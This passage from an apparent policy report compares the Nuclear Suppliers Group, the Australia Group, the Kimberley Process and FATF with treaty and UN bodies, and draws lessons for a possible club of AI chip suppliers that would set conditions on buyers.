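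The 1978 guidelines require a buyer's government to give formal assurances before a supplier approves a sale. For the most sensitive goods, the buyer must also promise not to pass them on without the supplier's consent. Suppliers are to take particular care with plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because both can yield material for bombs.

The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding, and the group does not make collective decisions on export licences. To discourage undercutting, members have since 1992 notified one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and the others do not approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan handles its documents, the United States runs its information system, and Germany hosts its website.

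The NSG can be this small because the IAEA negotiates safeguards agreements with buyers, sends inspectors, and publishes the NSG's guidelines to all IAEA member states. Suppliers decide when to insist on inspections, and the IAEA carries them out. A chip club could easily copy the NSG's light organisation, but the UN's AI Panel has no inspectors who could do this work for it.

### How a rule moved between the club and the treaty

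Under the original condition of supply, safeguards could cover only imported goods and the material they produced, so a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and build bombs at another site with its own equipment. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all of a country's current and future nuclear activities.

The NSG's later rule making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply began as a demand from the treaty side. At the NPT conference of 1990, while the NSG was inactive (1978 to 1991), the committee reviewing Article III recommended that suppliers require these safeguards. The NSG adopted the rule at its 1992 meeting in Warsaw, and the NPT's members then endorsed it. In its own account, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the group credits the 1990 recommendations with helping to revive it.

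The endorsement came in 1995, when the treaty's members also agreed to extend it indefinitely. Paragraph 12 of the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (1995) makes full-scope safeguards and a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons a "necessary precondition" for new supply arrangements with non-nuclear-weapon states.

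The drafting record published by the United Nations (1995) shows that delegates argued over the wording of this rule. One delegation said it could not find in its notes that anyone had added "full-scope" to the text. Austria's delegate replied that he had proposed it himself, because in his view Article III.2 already rested on that principle. Russia wanted the rule to exempt existing contracts, and the final text refers to "new supply arrangements".

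The rule put no new burden on most of the states at the conference, because non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT already had to accept full-scope safeguards under the treaty. The burden fell on states outside the treaty, and the Acronym Institute reports that the conference sought to put pressure on three of them: Israel, India and Pakistan. A safety condition on chips would instead burden most UN member states.

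### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to start civil nuclear trade, which the 1992 rule prohibited. India had nuclear weapons, but it counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it first tested one after the treaty's cut-off date. It also refused to open its military sites to inspectors. The United States therefore asked the NSG for an exemption.

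The NSG decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption for India. At the September 2008 meeting in Vienna, more than a dozen governments, including China and Japan, at first tried to do so, according to CBS News. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls for two amendments, one to end trade automatically if India tested another weapon and one to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded an exemption without such terms.

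American officials, including Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, lobbied the other governments hard. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They gave way after small changes to the text and a statement by India's foreign minister repeating existing policies, including a voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Austria called India's promises decisive. The Arms Control Association quotes a diplomat from another delegation, who told Reuters that many members had felt pressured by the Americans.

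On 6 September, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) allowed its members to sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India's military facilities remained closed to inspectors. Members must tell one another about certain sales they approve, and any member can call a meeting if it thinks one is needed.

New Zealand, Ireland and Japan declared that a new Indian test would or should end the exemption, but the text contains no such clause. The group decides by consensus, so any single government could have kept the ban in place before 6 September, and any single government has since been able to stop the group from restoring it.

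The exception for India shows that the NPT's legal requirements constrained the suppliers more than the conference's political endorsement did. Once the most powerful supplier wanted the exception, the group set aside its own 1992 rule and departed from paragraph 12 of the 1995 decision, which had asked for full-scope safeguards on exactly this kind of sale. No NPT conference gave the group permission, and none had the power to stop it. The group did keep inspections of the goods sold to India, which Article III.2 of the treaty legally requires.

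The IAEA had a limited part in this. Its 35-member Board of Governors had approved an inspection agreement for India's civil facilities on 1 August 2008, and no supplier could lawfully ship anything until that agreement was in force. But the agency had no say over the exemption itself. The IAEA's *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008) passed the decision on to member states "for information".

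Rice called the exemption a big step forward for the nonproliferation system. It brought more of India's civil programme under inspection, and India promised to bring its export controls into line with the NSG's. But Pierre Goldschmidt argued in *NSG Membership* (2011) that the exemption undermines the credibility of the whole system, since India had never joined the NPT. His objection seems stronger, because other countries had given up nuclear weapons and opened every facility to inspectors to buy the same goods, while India obtained them and kept its weapons.

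At the next NPT conference, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, defended the rule that the suppliers had abandoned. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties (2010) called on all parties to prohibit any nuclear transfer to a non-member inconsistent with the 1995 decision. Their paper singled out Israel as a state that should receive nothing. An endorsement by a universal body can therefore constrain suppliers slightly, because other states can cite it against them, though in this case it did not change the outcome.

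A later dispute concerned China, which joined the NSG in 2004 and sold reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. China defended the sales as part of an agreement made before it joined. India Writes' *India's NSG Membership*, an Indian commentary, calls the sales a clear violation because China had assured the group that it would export only two reactors. The commentary is hardly neutral, but the dispute illustrates a general weakness of the NSG, which has no procedure for punishing a member.

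India also applied to join the NSG. The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up* reported that in 2016 Brazil, Switzerland and four other members raised questions about how the group should admit a state outside the NPT. The group had 48 members in May 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), the same number as in 2022, so India appears to remain outside.

### The Australia Group

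Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group, a club of chemical exporters, in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. The group has grown from 15 countries to 42 and the European Union, and Australia remains its permanent chair and secretariat, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister (Wong, 2025). The group first met 12 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, though the Biological Weapons Convention had already been in force for a decade.

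The Australia Group keeps common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment whose export its members control. Many of these goods have legitimate industrial uses. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* notes that the group's decisions require consensus. Members take on no legal obligations, and each government decides on its own licences.

Neither convention mentions the Australia Group, and neither is linked to it as directly as Article III.2 is to the trigger list. All of the group's members nevertheless belong to both conventions, and they maintain that it carries out their treaty duties. In describing its origins, the group argues that export licences help members fulfil Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Articles I and III of the Biological Weapons Convention.

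These articles forbid a state to help anyone acquire the banned weapons. A government that let its companies ship nerve-agent ingredients to any customer could easily break that duty without meaning to. The argument is therefore a plausible case for national export controls, but it does not show that the conventions call for a closed group of 42 countries to write the lists.

### The dispute over peaceful trade

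The conventions also contain promises about trade. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and that impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and equipment for peaceful use.

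Iran and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement have long objected to export controls. They argue that if a state has joined a convention and accepted its duties, a group of suppliers has no right to treat it as a suspect and make it pass a second test. Iran (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the chemical convention, that implementation must be "non-discriminatory", and aligned itself with a statement on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement and China. In December 2025 Iran made the same demand about the biological convention, so that all states could benefit from scientific progress.

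The Non-Aligned states made the nuclear version of this complaint in more detail in a 2010 paper. They objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and asked suppliers to lift all limits on nuclear trade with NPT parties that have full-scope safeguards. They also rejected the idea that some peaceful technology is too "sensitive" to sell, since the treaty makes no such exception.

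Members of the Australia Group reply that requiring a licence for an export does not ban it. The Australia Group (2026) holds that export controls provide the trust that makes trade in sensitive goods possible. The NSG reports that its members have refused listed goods to only a few NPT parties.

The legal dispute depends largely on the word "incompatible" in Article XI. If the duty not to assist weapons programmes requires governments to check their exports, controls are compatible with the convention, even when they burden another party. Critics answer that the convention has its own rules for transfers and its own inspectors. No court has decided between these readings.

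Experience supports the suppliers' view that treaty membership does not prove compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in May 2026 the head of the OPCW reported a significant find of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared. The suppliers' case is even stronger for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate whose independent findings exporters could rely on.

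The critics' objection to procedure is stronger, because the states that face the controls have no vote on the lists. The NSG acknowledges this concern in its account of itself. Some critics have changed their position when they could join. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, India and Mexico were once sceptical of the suppliers' clubs and later joined one or more of them.

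### Have the controls slowed proliferation?

The NSG reports that in the early 1990s an NPT party was found to have been running a secret weapons programme despite the export controls then in force. The NSG does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. The country had bought dual-use goods that were not on the NSG's control list and used them to build equipment that was on it. The NSG responded in 1992 by creating a list of dual-use goods, and in 2004 it added a rule for unlisted goods that may be intended for a weapons programme.

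This is a single case, and it came to light because the controls had failed. It shows where the gap was, but not how many other programmes the controls delayed, or how much faster Iraq would have moved without them.

According to the Arms Control Association, the restrictions that followed India's 1974 test, and then the NSG's 1992 rule, effectively shut the country out of world nuclear trade. The controls evidently hurt India, which wanted them ended so badly that Singh risked his coalition government over the agreement with Washington. But India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, six years after the NSG tightened its rule, and so did Pakistan. Years of denial did not persuade either country to give up its weapons, though both programmes were well under way by 1992, so we cannot tell from this history whether an earlier rule would have prevented them.

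Syria is a discouraging example for chemical weapons, because it kept undeclared stocks despite the convention's inspections and four decades of coordinated export controls. The discovery of these stocks does not show where or when Syria obtained the materials, so the controls may still have made the programme smaller or slower.

The NSG also states that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If so, the controls reach their intended targets, but a refusal has an effect only if the buyer cannot find the goods elsewhere or make them at home. A proper test would compare how long similar programmes took with and without the controls. This is very hard because the programmes are secret, suppliers apply the controls to the countries most determined to get weapons, and treaties, alliances and inspections change over the same years. The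 evidence is consistent with the controls causing some delay and extra cost for weapons programmes, but it does not establish how much.

### Deadlock in the clubs and in the treaty

Four such clubs cover weapons-related exports. The NSG covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. All four decide by consensus. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, and SIPRI reports that Russia has been vetoing new items for the other three clubs' lists.

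The NSG's members agreed changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the IAEA published them together in April 2026. The 2025 change only adjusted the temperature range in an existing entry on turboexpanders, which are machines for cooling gas. The NSG can apparently still correct its lists, but it has difficulty extending them to new technology.

The Australia Group is working better. At its June 2026 meeting in Paris, it updated its lists and criticised Russia by name over chemical weapons. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro pledged to follow its rules without joining, the first countries to do so formally since Kazakhstan in 2015. Members can reach consensus more easily because neither Russia nor China has a vote. According to SIPRI, China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled, partly because members worried about Chinese exports.

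A chip club would face the same choice about whether to admit China. China could veto new rules as a member, but if left out it would be free to sell to any buyer the club turned away.

Individual governments have acted despite Russia's vetoes. When members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree on several proposals after 2022, they kept discussing controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there, then adopted those controls as national and EU rules. They could do this because the lists get their legal force from national law. But acting separately reduces coordination, which leaves more room for suppliers to disagree about what to sell.

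The United States, once a leader of all four clubs, has become less interested in them. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. American limits on advanced chips for China, which began to widen in 2018, often went beyond the clubs' lists. They also differ in principle because they single out one country, while the clubs' lists apply to every buyer.

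The NPT's own conferences have done worse, and none has agreed on a final document since 2010. The 2026 conference failed mainly because its members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of the treaty, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference president then proposed a purely procedural agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

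The trigger lists kept working despite all these failures because they are based on Article III.2 and national law, neither of which needs renewal. A chip club that applied the UN's "common understandings" of 2027 would have no treaty article to rely on, so it would have nothing to implement if governments could not agree on a text or never updated it.

### The four questions put to both groups

| Question | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
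|---|---|---|
| Where does its authority come from? | Members' export laws, with a legal minimum in NPT Article III.2 | Members' export laws |
| Whose rule prevails in a conflict? | The club's prevailed over the 1995 decision in the case of India, but it stayed within Article III.2 | Unsettled in law; in practice members keep their controls |
| Who reports to whom? | The chair briefs NPT conferences, and the IAEA publishes the guidelines | The group publishes its lists, and treaty officials brief its members |
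| Who belongs to both? | 48 governments, beside 191 NPT parties | 42 countries, all of them parties to both conventions |

By Henning and Pratt's test, neither group is subordinate to a treaty body, because no such body has a recognised right to direct it. The NSG comes closer than the Australia Group, since its chair addresses the NPT conference on the group's behalf and the 2000 conference requested that suppliers be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear energy. But the request was not binding, and the NSG itself decides how to respond. It answered a 1995 call for openness with seminars and later a website.

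In the Australia Group, reporting runs mostly the other way, from the treaty bodies to the group. At the 2026 meeting, an OPCW official described the agency's work in Syria, and the head of the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit gave an update on negotiations. At the OPCW, the Australian Government (2026) supported the group in its own national statement. These contacts are friendly and useful, but they give the treaty bodies no control over the group.

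Members of the Australia Group therefore see it as a separate layer, which decides on exports while the OPCW verifies compliance. Critics see it as a rival, because the chemical convention already has its own rules on trade. The NSG is harder to classify, because the same club can relate to a universal body differently on different questions. It implements Article III.2 of the NPT, goes well beyond it on technology and dual-use goods, and in 2008 acted against a decision of the treaty's conference.

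### Where chips differ from uranium and precursors

The nuclear model appeals to people who design rules for AI chips because it combines a few suppliers, a clear condition for supply and an inspectorate. But chips differ from weapons materials in several ways, some of which would make a supplier club's work easier.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list works because few goods on it have any use outside nuclear plants. Suppliers could write a similarly precise list of AI hardware, since high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are almost as specific to AI. But most uses of AI are civilian, and the same processors that design medicines can help plan cyberattacks. An IAEA inspector can measure uranium and compare the amount with the records, whereas counting chips shows how much computing a buyer can do but not what the buyer does with it.

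The chemical precursors that the Australia Group controls are the closer comparison to chips, since industry uses large amounts of them legitimately. Suppliers of these chemicals look at the customer and the stated purpose. That works less well for chips, because a customer can rent out computing power over the internet to people the supplier has never heard of.

An AI chip loses most of its value within several years, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to return for each new generation. This gives suppliers repeated chances to enforce or change their conditions. The NSG had no such hold over India once India could make its own weapons material. Nuclear suppliers must also think about safeguards that last indefinitely, because half of any stock of plutonium-239 is still there after 24,000 years.

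Rapid change would also make the club's lists hard to keep current. The NSG sends its changes to the IAEA for publication only every three years, and its last fundamental review of the lists ran from 2010 to 2013. A performance limit for chips could be out of date before such a review ended. A club that needed consensus for each revision would probably fall behind.

NSG suppliers ask the buyer's government for formal assurances, which suits the sale of a few reactors to state-backed utilities. NVIDIA and its competitors sell very large numbers of chips to private companies, often through server makers and resellers. A government can promise that its utility will not move a reactor abroad, but it would struggle to promise the same for every data centre and reseller on its territory. The Australia Group manages with national licences even though the chemical industry is also mostly private,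 so a chip club could work too. However, much of the checking would fall to firms that earn money from each sale.

The largest difference is that chip buyers have made no commitment comparable to renouncing nuclear weapons, and no agency inspects how they use AI. When nuclear suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, most buyers had already renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, and buyers could meet the condition by signing a standard agreement with an existing agency. The UN's AI bodies cannot fill this gap, and their terms exclude military uses, even though preventing military use was the goal that the nuclear suppliers shared with the NPT. A chip club that wanted to follow the NSG would first have to decide what buyers should promise, and then find someone to check that they comply.

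## The Kimberley Process and the Financial Action Task Force: clubs endorsed by the UN

The UN has endorsed two other clubs more firmly than it did the weapons suppliers. The Kimberley Process controls trade in rough diamonds, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Both operate outside the UN. The General Assembly asked governments to create the diamond scheme and has supported it ever since. The Security Council has urged every state to follow FATF's standards.

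The Kimberley Process and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) both make outsiders accept conditions in return for access, as a chip club would. Neither is strictly a supplier club, because the Kimberley Process includes diamond buyers as well as producers, and FATF's members control access to large banking markets rather than a physical good.

### A certificate for rough diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone funded their wars with diamonds. The Security Council banned trade in the rebels' stones, but dealers could mix them with legal ones, and customs officers could not tell them apart. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* explains that the General Assembly took the next step because the Council could impose sanctions but had no mandate to write general rules for world trade. A certification scheme also needed the agreement of many more governments.

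African producer states began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000. That December, in *A/RES/55/56* (2000), the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a detailed scheme, in close collaboration with the diamond industry, and asked the participating countries to report on their progress by its next session. In March 2002 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution urging them to finish the scheme, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2002). The scheme began on 1 January 2003.

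Under the Kimberley Process, a government that exports rough diamonds must send them in a sealed container with a certificate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which wrote the scheme into European law, defines the certificate as a forgery-resistant document identifying a shipment that meets the scheme's requirements. Customs officers in the importing country check the seal and the certificate. The European Commission's proposal for the law, *COM(2002)455* (2002), states that participants must refuse shipments without a certificate and must not export to countries outside the scheme. Participants also monitor one another's internal controls.

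The ban on trade with outsiders pushes states to join, because producers that stay out lose their legal buyers and trading centres lose their legal supply. This works only if the participants cover nearly the whole market, which they did from the start. The Council of the European Union noted that the negotiating states represented "practically all international trade in rough diamonds". The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant, according to *Kimberley Process Chair updates UN General Assembly*, a press release from DMCC, Dubai's commodities centre.

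The Kimberley Process's founding document opens participation on a "global, non-discriminatory basis" (Kimberley Process, 2008). In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, existing members can keep an applicant out indefinitely. A diamond-trading country that finds the Kimberley rules burdensome can at least join and help write them.

### What the UN's support added

The General Assembly continued to support the scheme. In 2003 it encouraged all member states to take part and said that the scheme could help enforce the Security Council's sanctions, according to UN News' *General Assembly welcomes certification plan to stem trade in conflict diamonds*. The Security Council had "strongly supported" the scheme that January, in resolution 1459, as a contribution against trafficking, according to the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/58/290*. In March 2020 the Assembly passed another supportive resolution,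 which India introduced, according to the World Diamond Council's *UN General Assembly Passes Resolution Endorsing Role* (2020).

In return, the scheme's chair reports to the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate the report and recommend changes, but it cannot admit or expel participants or rewrite the rules. AWDC's *Rough diamonds*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond industry body, points out that the scheme cannot legislate either. Each participant has to carry out decisions through its own laws.

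The Security Council has relied on the scheme's rules, as it has on FATF's, though both bodies are much smaller than the UN. When it ended its ban on diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire in April 2014, it cited the country's progress towards meeting Kimberley requirements as one reason.

### A waiver from trade law

The ban on trading diamonds with non-participants could break two WTO rules if the non-participant belonged to the WTO. A WTO member must generally treat all other members' goods equally, and it may not simply prohibit imports or exports.

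In 2003 the WTO's members agreed by consensus to waive these obligations for the scheme. The trade magazine JCK reported that the WTO justified the waiver by citing "the extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue" and the damage that conflict diamonds did to peace and security. Governments still rely on the waiver, which expires unless renewed. Malaysia's entry in the WTO's register of trade restrictions, *Malaysia #6472 (v.3)*, covers a 2023 order and cites a request for an extension of the waiver. The EU's entry, *European Union #229 (v.4)*, also cites the waiver as its justification.

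Only the WTO could grant this exemption. The General Assembly's resolutions probably made it easier to obtain, because many WTO members had already called for the scheme at the UN.

Chip-supplying states already restrict exports without a WTO waiver. They can invoke the WTO's security exception, which lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. A licence rule meant to keep chips out of foreign weapons programmes fits that exception fairly well, but a rule that makes a hospital group or a software company test its models for safety fits less well, especially if the supplier insists that the purpose is civilian to stay within the UN bodies' non-military remit. A waiver would settle the matter, but China, a WTO member that filed a complaint there against American chip controls in December 2022, could prevent consensus.

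### Where the diamond scheme has failed

The scheme's definition of a conflict diamond covers only stones that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. If a government's own soldiers kill miners or seize a mine, the diamonds can still receive certificates. Participants decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a wider definition, and have done so repeatedly. The General Assembly welcomed talks on the definition in 2020. A team was still considering a revision in May 2024, according to the World Diamond Council's *The WDC's Kimberley Process Task Force at the 2024 KP Intersessional* (2024).

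Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the trade in the 1990s, left the scheme in December 2011. One of its reasons was the scheme's decision to allow exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where government forces had killed miners.

The war in Ukraine exposed the same weakness. Russia is a major producer, and its diamonds finance a state rather than a rebel movement. *EU Blasts KP Chair's Comments, Plenary's Lack of Progress* (Meirovich, 2024) reports that the scheme's annual meeting failed for a third year to address the war's consequences for the diamond trade, after continued Russian objections. The EU complained that this failure damaged the scheme's credibility and the reputation of natural diamonds. By then, the EU and the G7 had imposed their own bans on Russian diamonds.

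At the same meeting, participants lifted an eleven-year embargo on the Central African Republic. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* points out that the scheme then no longer labelled any diamonds "conflict". Yet the International Crisis Group had reported a month earlier that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas. The absence of labelled conflict diamonds therefore reflects the scheme's definition and politics more than the level of violence around mines.

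The scheme's effect even on rebels is hard to judge. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first certificates, so the scheme cannot have ended them. It may have made diamonds harder for later rebels to sell, but nobody can observe how many they would have sold without it.

### How FATF writes and spreads its standards

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 as a temporary task force against drug money. Its sixteen original members were the G7, eight other rich countries and the European Commission (Nershi 2021, *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*). In 1990 FATF published forty recommendations for national laws. It added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

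FATF has no treaty. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes it as a voluntary organisation of 39 members with a staff of 65 in Paris. Its standards set out what governments should require of their banks, such as verifying customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments.

FATF members assess one another. According to U4's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015), a guide for aid agencies, each evaluation takes about a year. Assessors from several other member countries, led by a representative of FATF's secretariat, visit the country under review. They grade each part of its law on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and in more recent evaluations they also assess whether the laws work in practice.

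FATF has disciplined its own members. Nershi writes that it threatened to remove Austria, which then dropped a financial secrecy law. It later threatened Turkey with suspension. Zerden writes that FATF excluded Russia from leadership and advisory roles in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, and it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. The Kimberley Process, by contrast, could not put the war on its agenda.

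Most countries are not FATF members. To reach them, FATF and its members set up nine regional bodies, which together with FATF cover more than 200 economies. Countries that join a regional body promise to follow FATF's standards and undergo evaluations, but joining does not give them a seat among the FATF members who adopt those standards. The political scientist Julia Morse called this "a very unequal system" in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center and said it began with a degree of coercion.

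The Security Council gave FATF's recommendations more weight with states that are not FATF members. In resolution 1617 (2005), which mainly concerned sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, it strongly urged all UN members to implement them. It repeated the call in resolution 2462 (2019), on terrorist financing, this time for FATF's revised standards. Both resolutions contain binding orders on other matters, but the Council only urged states to follow FATF's recommendations, so ignoring one does not by itself breach a state's duties under the UN Charter.

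### The lists

FATF first tried to force outsiders to comply in 2000. It reviewed 29 jurisdictions, blacklisted 15, and gave its members a range of penalties to use against them, from warnings to full economic sanctions. Nearly all of the 15 changed their policies quickly. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, the largest offshore centres on the list, met every demand. Only the small island state of Nauru moved too slowly to satisfy FATF.

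FATF has used its present listing system since February 2010. A country that receives enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing, and then has time to show progress. If it does not improve enough, FATF names it publicly. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their problems under FATF's monitoring. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and in the period Morse studied, FATF asked its members to take countermeasures against only two countries, Iran and North Korea.

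Banks use FATF's lists to judge risk, because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. FATF does not tell banks to stop lending to most listed countries, but they may take longer to check payments from a listed country, charge more for them or drop the country's banks as customers. Banks in the listed country then press their government to satisfy FATF. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement.

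### Does listing change national laws?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tested this by tracking when countries criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard. It used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. At each point in time, the model compares listed and unlisted countries that still have no such law and estimates the ratio of the listed countries' adoption rate to that of the unlisted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that listing made no difference.

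The ratio is 8.8 in the simplest model in Morse's appendix, which covers 132 countries and 72 adoptions between 2010 and 2015. In other versions it ranges from about 6 to 10. Morse said in the UCLA talk that almost all listed countries had a strong law after 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

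FATF does not choose countries at random, so listed and unlisted countries may differ in other ways. The model controls for several differences, including whether a country's grades made it eligible for listing. Eligibility alone had almost no effect, which suggests that countries did not speed up just because they had bad grades. But a listed country also gets an action plan and regular monitoring, so the ratio measures the combined effect of these and publicity, not of publicity alone. Because of missing data, the model with the most control variables covers only 87 countries and 39 adoptions.

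The timing supports Morse's conclusion. After 11 September 2001 the Security Council ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing, and in 2005 it endorsed FATF's standards. Yet by Morse's count only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, compared with more than 100 in 2015, after the new lists began. The UN resolutions may have made FATF's demands more acceptable, but they had achieved little by themselves.

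Researchers disagree about whether the lists cause financial harm. Morse reports in an appendix that loans from foreign banks to banks in listed countries fell by about a quarter. However, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Nershi compared each country on the older blacklist with a weighted average of similar unlisted countries. A third of the listed countries in the sample had lower income per person over the following decade than the comparison predicted. Poorer countries suffered almost no harm, while those with large service sectors suffered more. Nershi attributes the effect to threats from FATF's powerful members rather than to banks acting on their own.

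The effect on laws is therefore better established than the reason for it. Governments may have changed their laws because they feared losing money, whether or not banks would have withdrawn it. This uncertainty matters less for chips, because suppliers can refuse exports themselves instead of relying on banks.

A strong law may still have little effect on crime. Zerden notes that Morse's book does not test whether FATF's standards reduce money laundering or terrorist financing, as Morse acknowledges. According to Nershi, 96% of states comply or largely comply with the rule to make money laundering a crime. But when researchers posed as risky customers, firms followed the identification rules in only 30% of cases in the United States and 52% in the United Kingdom. A chip club could face the same problem if it made buyers pass AI safety laws and then checked only the text of those laws.

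### Rules that poorer states did not write

FATF listed 57 countries between 2010 and mid-2016, most of them developing countries, and 46 had left the list by the end of that period. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found a similar pattern in June 2025, when twelve of the listed countries were in Africa and only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were in the Global North.

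Critics object that powerful economies impose their priorities on countries with no say in the standards. Morse gave the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws if it has little financial crime and few officials to enforce them. The standards can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When banks decide a poor country is not worth the risk, migrants find it harder to send money home, and local firms may struggle to pay for imports.

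FATF's defenders can point to its published criteria and to the grey list itself, on which Morse counted at least eighteen official allies of the United States. Their presence is good evidence that Washington does not simply choose which countries are listed, but it does not answer the complaint about who writes the rules. A large financial centre can also do more damage than a small one with worse laws. Morse observed that even if only 1% of the money passing through the United States were criminal, the total would be very large.

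The published criteria seem to contribute to the lists' influence. The European Commission tried a similar list in 2019 and failed, which Zerden takes as a sign of FATF's greater expertise and legitimacy. A chip club that named unsafe buyers would need published criteria and trained assessors too, or buyers would see its list as a political weapon.

### What each club and the UN gained

| Question | Kimberley Process | FATF |
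|---|---|---|
| Where does its authority come from? | Participants' own laws, after the General Assembly called for a scheme | Members' own laws and their weight in world finance |
| Whose rule prevails in a conflict? | No direct clash so far; the Assembly has not tried to impose a definition | Little conflict, because FATF tells states to carry out UN rules |
| Who reports to whom? | The chair reports to the General Assembly | FATF works with UN counterterrorism bodies but does not answer to them |
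| Who belongs to both? | 60 participants, representing 86 countries | 39 members in 2022, with regional bodies extending the standards to most other UN members |

The General Assembly's endorsement gave the Kimberley Process a public mandate and helped it recruit almost every country in the rough diamond trade. The UN received regular reports and had some influence over the agenda, but it did not control the Process. When the participants could not agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, the Assembly could only welcome their discussions.

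In FATF's case, the Security Council gave non-member states a reason to follow rules that the members had written. The Council gained even less formal control, because FATF can change its standards, membership and lists without asking it. But the UN got practical help in return. FATF's standards tell governments to join the UN's 1999 convention on terrorist financing and to freeze the assets of people under Security Council sanctions, and FATF evaluators check whether they do. On these points FATF acts much like a UN implementing body, although it decides for itself how to grade governments.

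By Henning and Pratt's test, neither club is subordinate to the UN. Endorsement can make a club more legitimate without making it accountable.

### Which endorsement could a chip club obtain?

The Security Council is not bound by the "non-military" limit on the Panel and the Dialogue, so it could in principle endorse chip rules that address military risks. But China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. China did not veto the endorsement of FATF in 2005, two years before it became a member, so a permanent member may accept a club that it has not joined. However, all five permanent members wanted to stop terrorist financing, and FATF was not meant to restrain any of them. China would have a strong reason to veto a club that restricted its own supply of chips. The chip club proposed in Chips for Peace, which cites FATF as a model, could therefore copy FATF's evaluations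 more easily than it could win similar backing from the Security Council.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which created the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly could ask the states that supply and buy chips to design a scheme and report back within a year, as it did for diamonds in 2000. It could make this request in the common understandings of 2027 or in a separate resolution at the September review.

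Suppliers would have to offer something to win that vote. African producers started the diamond talks to protect their legitimate exports, and importing countries wanted to keep conflict diamonds out of their shops, so both sides had a reason to check certificates. A company that needs computing power has no such reason to turn away an uncertified chip, and its government may welcome the chip. Most governments came to the first Dialogue asking for more capacity, so a majority might support safety conditions only if certified buyers were assured access to chips. Suppliers could not promise that access if they wanted to remain free to refuse any buyer.

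Taiwan would be less of an obstacle in a chip club than it is inside the UN. It belongs to FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific under the name Chinese Taipei, and the Kimberley Process recognises its diamond traders as meeting the scheme's requirements. Both clubs kept UN support despite these arrangements. But Taiwan is a minor participant in the diamond trade and would be central to a chip club, so China might not be as tolerant.

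## Pax Silica: the US-led coalition on chips and AI supply chains

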